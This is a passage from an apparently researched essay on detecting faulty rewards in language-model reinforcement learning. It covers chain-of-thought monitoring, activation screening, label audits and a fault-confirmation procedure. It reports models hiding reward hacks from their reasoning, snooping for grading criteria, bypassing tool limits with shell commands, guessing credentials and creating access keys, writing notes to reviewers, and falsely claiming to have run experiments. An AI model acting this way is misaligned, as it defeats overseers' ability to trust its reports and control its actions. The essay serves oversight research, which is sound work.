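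The penalty could conceivably help on other problems, where honest attempts and hacks still compete. OpenAI tested this on reward hacking and found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent.

Rewarding candour has a similar flaw. If training rewarded a model for writing that a label might be wrong, the model would have a reason to write this on every problem. The remark would then appear as often with correct labels as with wrong ones, so it would no longer help find the 48 wrong labels. Training can make activations less informative too, since a model trained against a probe can learn to evade it.

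### Accidental penalties and exposures

Google has measured this effect in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

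During the run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with the 26% figure, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
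| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacking increased, and hacks that the text didn't mention roughly quadrupled. But a developer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the text would have seen a 10% improvement, and one who counted hacking-related words would have seen a much larger improvement.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned hacks about equally often throughout, so the penalty, rather than training alone, probably caused the silence in the affected run. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in larger runs.

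Anthropic made a related mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. According to a passage quoted in a comment on the post, the larger error occurred in training on operating graphical interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments.

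A grader that can see the reasoning may ignore it, so exposure doesn't necessarily lead to a penalty. But exposure makes the evidence on answer thrashing in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview harder to interpret, because a grader that gave tidy reasoning higher scores could have taught these models to write less about a conflict without removing it. Exposure affected both models, so it doesn't obviously explain why thrashing was rarer in Mythos Preview, but it is another reason not to assume that wrong labels became rarer to the same degree.

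Redwood argues that the larger error would have been easy to catch. If someone had read the grader's exact input in 100 random episodes, about eight would have contained the chain of thought, and the chance of finding none would have been about 0.02%. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affected 0.01% of episodes. For errors that rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

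Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models write less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He guesses that Claude doesn't sharply separate its private reasoning from its visible output, so training on the output also shapes the reasoning. He expects this pressure to mainly affect what a model writes when it doesn't need to, and to affect the steps it must write out to solve the task less. On a hard geometry problem, training might therefore remove remarks about the strange answer but leave the derivation of 24 in the text. This is a reason to prefer comparing the derived and submitted answers over searching for complaints.

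OpenAI has also disclosed such accidents, although Redwood's post says it had apparently avoided the problem. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found reasoning had been graded in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a reader can identify what a model is doing), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

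The Google and OpenAI results may be compatible. Google's penalty targeted the behaviour that the model stopped mentioning, whereas a grader that happens to see some reasoning may exert only weak pressure in no particular direction. OpenAI expects monitorability to decline if the pressure is strong enough.

### Silence without a penalty on the reasoning

Reasoning can become less honest even when no grader reads it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit them anyway during reinforcement learning. Their reasoning matched the hacking in a run without a KL penalty, but not in a run with one.

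Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point. For each passage the model writes, the penalty subtracts β × ln(p/q) from the reward, where p is the current model's probability of writing that passage, q is the starting model's, and β sets the strength. Suppose the current model has a one in ten chance of admitting to a hack, but the starting model, which tended to follow the instruction, had a one in a million chance. With β = 0.01, the penalty for the admission is 0.01 × ln(100,000), or about 0.12 points. The hack is also unlike the starting model's behavior, but it earns the reward and the admission doesn't.

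This plausibly explains the difference, although two runs are too few to establish it. It would also apply to the triangle problem. A starting model would rarely write that it keeps typing the wrong number, so a KL penalty would slightly penalize thrashing even if nobody intended it to.

More capable models may also have less need to write out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two imperfect indicators of this problem. One is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. This improves with a better underlying text predictor and with some changes to the model's architecture. The other is how well a model can control what its reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become harder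 to monitor as models become more intelligent.

The first indicator matters more for wrong labels. A model that can find the triangle's area in a single pass doesn't have to write 24, so its text could contain only a confident 48 even if the conflict strongly affects its activations.

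## Can these signals find faulty rewards during a training run?

Signals inside a model have already led developers to at least one faulty training task. Anthropic screened activations on a large scale while training Claude Mythos Preview, and one alarm led it to a task with a missing tool. But Anthropic published only examples, so outsiders can't tell how many alarms were false or how many faults the screening missed. Simpler checks would probably find most wrong labels sooner, but conflict signals look more useful for tasks that have no stored answer.

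### Screening Claude's training transcripts

Anthropic's procedure for Mythos Preview had five steps:

1. Choose concepts to watch for, including reward hacking, deception, awareness of being evaluated and distress. Use pairs of contrasting texts to find the SAE features that match each concept, and add features that stood out in earlier investigations.
2. Sample transcripts periodically during post-training.
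3. Record each feature's highest activation anywhere in a transcript. Flag the transcript if that value is in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a collection that shows what is normal.
4. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into clusters. Discard the clusters where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. Filter the rest for concerning behaviour, and read the worst clusters by hand.

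The procedure flags a transcript when its highest activation crosses a threshold, so even a brief burst can be enough, but longer transcripts are more likely to be flagged. If each stretch of 1,000 tokens had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would have a 1% chance and one of 100,000 tokens nearly 10%. Unless developers compare transcripts of similar length, they may mostly be flagging long tasks.

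In one published case, the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the task left it without a deletion tool. It decided to empty the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered this. The solution was valid, so neither the pass rate nor the final answer would have revealed a problem. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general, since it seemed to represent this one as morally binding.

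This is the closest documented case of an internal signal leading to the discovery of a faulty task. But the competition was between finishing the job and respecting an apparent restriction, not between two answers like 24 and 48. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the guilt feature flagged tasks that weren't faulty.

In another case, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for anything related to scoring. The model eventually found the grading criteria. In a third case, the model couldn't complete a browser task with its tools, so it opened the application finder and ran shell commands from there, while features for snooping and bypassing security were active. Neither case involves a wrong label, but a model that can read its grading criteria can also change them.

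Anthropic fixed some of the problems the screening exposed. It never used the activations directly as a training signal, but Redwood Research points out that merely selecting against the hacking that developers observe may favour hacking they miss.

### Distress in the text

Anthropic also used language models to rate the emotional tone of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. Near the end of reinforcement learning, it found negative emotion in 3.6% of environments. The two main causes were repeated failure, sometimes in broken environments, and reasoning that went in circles, as in answer thrashing. The second accounted for most of the strongly negative cases. A smaller group of cases came from training on conversations with distressed users, whose mood the model sometimes echoed.

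Anthropic says that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and fix poorly framed tasks. The system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests that this is now rare. Anthropic estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress in training. The rest came up on tasks that were hard to do or hard to check. The 1% share may be low partly because developers had already repaired many broken or impossible tasks.

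*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models hack rewards, gives a reason to expect distress on sound tasks. Models learn most from problems at the edge of their ability, which they will probably fail on a single attempt but solve at least once in 64. If repeated failure activates the "desperate" vector, the vector should be active during much of normal training. The essay presents this as a guess, but it follows fairly naturally from the emotion experiments.

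### What the alarms cost to check

A threshold set by percentile guarantees false alarms. About 1% of ordinary transcripts will exceed the 99th percentile of a feature even when nothing is wrong with the training. With 20 independent features, 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, which is about 182,000 in every million. Related features tend to be active together, so the real number would be lower, but still far more than people could read.

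A search Anthropic ran for a different purpose shows the scale of the problem. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. An earlier search had missed one of the four because it didn't cover the relevant transcripts.

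Sampling can cause misses in the same way. If developers screen 1% of transcripts and a fault leaves a signal in only ten, they have about a 10% chance of screening any of them.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 problems, of which 2% have wrong labels. A conflict signal that flags 5% of the mislabelled problems finds 100 of the 2,000. The table shows how its precision depends on the share of the 98,000 correctly labelled problems that it also flags.

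| Sound problems flagged | False alarms | Wrong labels found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 91% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 490 | 100 | 17% | 5% |
| 1% | 980 | 100 | 9% | 5% |

Even at 17% precision, checking the flagged problems would be a good use of a reviewer's time, because only 2% of randomly chosen problems have wrong labels. Low recall is the bigger weakness, since 1,900 wrong labels stay in the training data in every row of the table.

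Repeated attempts at each problem let developers trade recall against precision. Suppose the model attempts each problem 80 times, and the signal appears in 0.5% of attempts at mislabelled problems and 0.01% of attempts at sound ones. Flagging every problem where the signal appears at least once would catch 661 mislabelled problems but also flag 781 sound ones, giving 46% precision and 33% recall. Requiring the signal to appear at least twice would flag only about three sound problems but catch only 122 mislabelled ones, giving 98% precision and 6% recall.

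This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. A memorised variable name could break that assumption by causing thrashing on repeated attempts at the same sound problem. If a model exploits a grader calmly, developers may never see a distress signal, however many attempts they screen.

### Which wrong labels do the most damage?

Low recall matters because wrong labels can harm training. Zhu and Kang found that real human errors in database-query tasks lowered accuracy by 5–12% compared with clean data. Some earlier experiments had suggested that models could learn about as well from entirely wrong labels as from clean ones, but Zhu and Kang found that the supposedly wrong labels in those experiments included correct ones. Once they fixed this, algorithms designed to tolerate bad labels did about as well as basic GRPO.

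The results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* fit Rad and colleagues' milder prediction that noise mainly slows learning if the rewards are still "positively informative". Roughly, the grader must pass right answers more often than wrong ones. A grader can meet this condition across a whole dataset and still violate it on the triangle problem, where it always fails the right answer, 24, and passes the wrong one, 48.

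*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) helps explain how a training run can absorb many individual errors. It studies training without stored labels, in which the model's most common answer serves as the label. Wrong labels can weaken the update or push it in the wrong direction. The second effect shrinks as the batch grows if the errors on different problems are unrelated, because they then largely cancel out. In five models, the update from these labels pointed in the same direction as the update from correct ones, within measurement error. Even so, training on correct labels produced the better model in the end.

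Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a small model, also trained on its own majority answers, that learned to answer "1" to almost everything. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1, while its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen steady progress.

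Developers should therefore look first for faults that repeat across tasks. A data source that omits the factor of one half from every triangle's area is more dangerous to the model's general ability than a single wrong answer of 48. Grouping alarms by task source is also worthwhile, because five weak alarms from one source may be more informative than one strong alarm.

### Cheaper checks on the answer

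Detecting the wrong label in the opening triangle example doesn't require a conflict signal. Seven of eight attempts answered 24, while the label was 48. The training system already has both numbers, so a short script could flag every problem where a large majority of attempts agree on an answer that contradicts the label. It would flag the triangle problem on the first pass, before training had reinforced 48 more than once.

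A majority can also be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for problems with two possible answers, the majority becomes unreliable once the chance of a correct attempt falls below one half. Extra attempts then make the majority less likely to be right. If the model is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine attempts will be right 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. On hard problems, even a large majority of attempts may share a mistake that the label corrects.

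It also has to happen early, because training on a wrong label changes the majority. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels for document images, describes a similar effect in supervised learning. Automated tools look for labels that disagree with the predictions of a model trained on the same data. When errors are frequent and systematic, the model learns them and becomes confident in the wrong labels, so the audit needed human reviewers to measure the error rate. In reinforcement learning, developers could avoid part of this effect by taking the majority from a snapshot of the model that hasn't yet trained on the problem.

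Other standard tools transfer poorly too. Some estimate how often annotators confuse one category with another, but Yang and colleagues point out that wrong answers in this kind of training don't come from a fixed list of categories. They propose Online Label Refinement, which corrects labels during training.

Developers can also track how the model's answers change between training steps. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks each problem's match rate, which measures how dominant the leading answer is, and its flip rate, the share of recent steps in which the leading answer changed. If the flip rate ever passes a threshold, the problem is permanently marked as having had competing answers. When the model later settles on one answer, the mark helps distinguish a wrong answer that took over from a right one that led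 all along.

This is a kind of conflict signature, spread over many training steps instead of one transcript, and recording it adds almost no overhead. The method was built for training on majority answers, so it would need adjusting for stored labels. On the triangle problem, the leading answer might change only once, from 24 to 48, which could leave the flip rate too low to trigger the mark. A better warning sign there would be a stable answer changing to match the label.

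### A second solver or grader

A different model can check the labels before training starts. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, used one model to solve each question and another to judge whether the result matched the answer key. One attempt per question confirmed about 80% of the dataset, and four more attempts at the remaining questions confirmed another 8%. The last 12% presumably includes both wrong keys and correct keys to questions too hard for the solver.

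The rule accepted a key if any attempt matched it, so it could accept a wrong key that reflects a common mistake. If the solver answered 48 one time in eight, at least one of five attempts would match the triangle's wrong key 49% of the time. Recording how often each answer came up would show that 24 was far more common.

For exploitable graders, a second grader can check whether cheating was rewarded. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 review training episodes for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On one set of environments, it flagged such attempts in 20–28% of episodes, depending on the model. But in a large family of coding environments, cheating was rewarded in only about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, down from 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. Combining the flag with the reward would pick out the few episodes where the grader had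 failed, whereas an alarm for attempted cheating alone would go off constantly.

Training also produces pass rates, which are useful evidence only when developers compare similar problems. If the model passes 95% of its attempts at other simple triangle problems, the chance that it would pass only one of eight attempts at this one is about six in a billion, so that result points to a faulty reward or an unusual problem. This evidence disappears once the model has learned to answer 48. For exploitable graders, a sudden jump from almost no passes to almost all passes would be a better warning sign.

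### Audits and the February rollback

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model had started to hack its rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two signs of the hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks whose prompts never mentioned a reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

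Both signs were in the model's output, and neither required a conflict between two answers. The account doesn't attribute the discovery to activations or emotional tone. The model also wrote the notes on tasks other than the ones where it had learned to write them. Anthropic believes the habit spread from environments where the prompt did mention a reviewer. Someone who inspected only the task where a strange note appeared might have found nothing wrong with that task.

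By spring, automated reviews covered all of Anthropic's environments before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag. Faults arrived faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. A better detector would not be enough on its own, because Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

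Manual review later found a fault in the training of Mythos 5.1. Some tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model any credentials, and training favoured attempts that guessed common passwords or, in extreme cases, created new access keys. When Anthropic then ran tests on computer tasks that had not shown this fault in training, every Claude model it tested tried to guess credentials in every attempt. A wider audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible.

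Anthropic had tested these environments before using them, but with older models that couldn't find some of the hacks. It has since found that weaker models can find more of them with much more computing time and better instructions. Audits therefore need to be repeated as models improve, because a newer model may exploit an environment that earlier models couldn't.

Carefully prepared tasks still need audits. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites two examples from benchmarks, which usually get more scrutiny than training data. The research group Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that expert mathematicians had reviewed. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found that 18.8% of the tasks it checked tested for behaviour the instructions didn't mention.

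The essay argues that interpretability isn't the bottleneck. It estimates that four to ten people could probably work out within a month or two why models misbehave, if they had a fair sample of the training environments and could read the reward code and chains of thought. That estimate may be optimistic, but the login fault and the notes to the reviewer support reading the code and chains of thought before turning to interpretability.

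### Tasks with no reference answer

Most of the answer checks need short answers to compare. A proof, an essay or a long coding task can be right in many ways, so eight attempts may have no common answer to count. The grader for such tasks is often another language model with a list of criteria, and a second grader with the same list may repeat the first one's mistakes.

Here too, the trained model may have information that the grader lacks. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* speculates that a model can detect when it's writing a poor answer to satisfy a list of criteria. The honesty reward in the February run could be an example if the model represented the extra disclaimers as useless to the reader, but nobody has reported whether it did.

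Developers could test this by showing the model pairs of its own attempts in a fresh conversation, with no mention of grading, and asking which serves the user better. If the model regularly prefers the attempt that scored lower, the grading criteria may be faulty. Activations would add to this evidence if they revealed the same preference as the model wrote attempts in which its reasoning never mentioned that preference.

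Anthropic has tried something similar on Mythos 5.1. It gave a Claude model readouts that describe Mythos 5.1's activations in words and had it look for places where they differed from what Mythos 5.1 wrote. In some transcripts, the readouts suggested that Mythos 5.1 considered a caveat important but left it out. In another, Mythos 5.1 reported that one version of a game strategy won decisively "in my runs", while the readouts indicated that it had never run the comparison. A grader that rewards confident reports could encourage this behaviour. But Anthropic mostly applied the method to transcripts that its behavioural monitors had already flagged, so the results don't show whether the readouts could find such cases on their own.

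A model could also report that a task seems broken. Anthropic's document on its aims for Claude's character says that unintended strategies are generally acceptable in a faulty training environment. When Anthropic let Mythos 5.1 edit this document, it changed that passage 98% of the time, adding that Claude should openly point out the fault. But in coding tasks where the solution had leaked into the files, it used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. So developers can't yet rely on models to tell them when a task is faulty.

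### From a flag to a confirmed fault

Whatever raises the alarm, developers still have to establish that the reward is wrong. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. **Save the evidence.** Keep the prompt, the tools, the stored answer, the grader's exact input and output, and the model snapshot.
2. **Rule out common false alarms.** Check whether the model was only reading about the concept or repeating a memorised sequence. Compare the signal with its level on sound tasks of similar length and difficulty.
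3. **Solve the task without seeing the label.** Use a person, or a model that hasn't trained on the problem. For a task with tools, they should use only the tools the model had.
4. **Test the grader.** Submit answers that are clearly right and clearly wrong. If 24 fails and 48 passes, the reward is wrong.
5. **Search for related faults.** Check other tasks from the same source, template or grader.
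6. **Repair the reward and retrain.** See whether the signal goes away.

Anyone who dismisses a flag should have to attach the worked solution and the grader's test results. That would make it harder to dismiss a real fault, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did. If the task passes steps 3 and 4, the model may have learned the behaviour on other tasks, as it did with the notes to the reviewer. The next step should be to check the tasks where that behaviour first earned a reward.

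The first five steps can establish that a reward is wrong, but only retraining can show that the reward caused the signal. Developers would train two copies of a snapshot taken before the model trained on the faulty task, one with the repaired reward and one with the original, keeping everything else the same. A later snapshot would make the result harder to interpret, because the model might already have memorised 48.

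| Signal with repaired reward | Signal with original reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Present | The faulty reward caused it |
| Present | Present | Difficulty, a memorised sequence or a fault in another task |
| Gone | Gone | The signal is too rare to measure, or the model now gives the rewarded answer without hesitation |

Checking the answers helps interpret the last row. If the copy with the original reward now writes 48 every time, the signal disappeared because that copy settled on the wrong answer.

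One problem is rarely enough for this test. At the earlier rate of 0.5% of attempts, a mislabelled problem has a 67% chance of showing no signal in its next 80 attempts, even if nobody repairs it. With 100 mislabelled problems, each copy would make 8,000 attempts, and the copy with the original rewards should show the signal about 40 times. The other copy should show it about once if the repair lowers the rate to the 0.01% seen on sound problems.

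Anthropic's February rollback included part of this test. The company returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to write notes to the reviewer, changed the environments and resumed training. It doesn't describe training a second copy on the unchanged environments, or report whether the notes came back.
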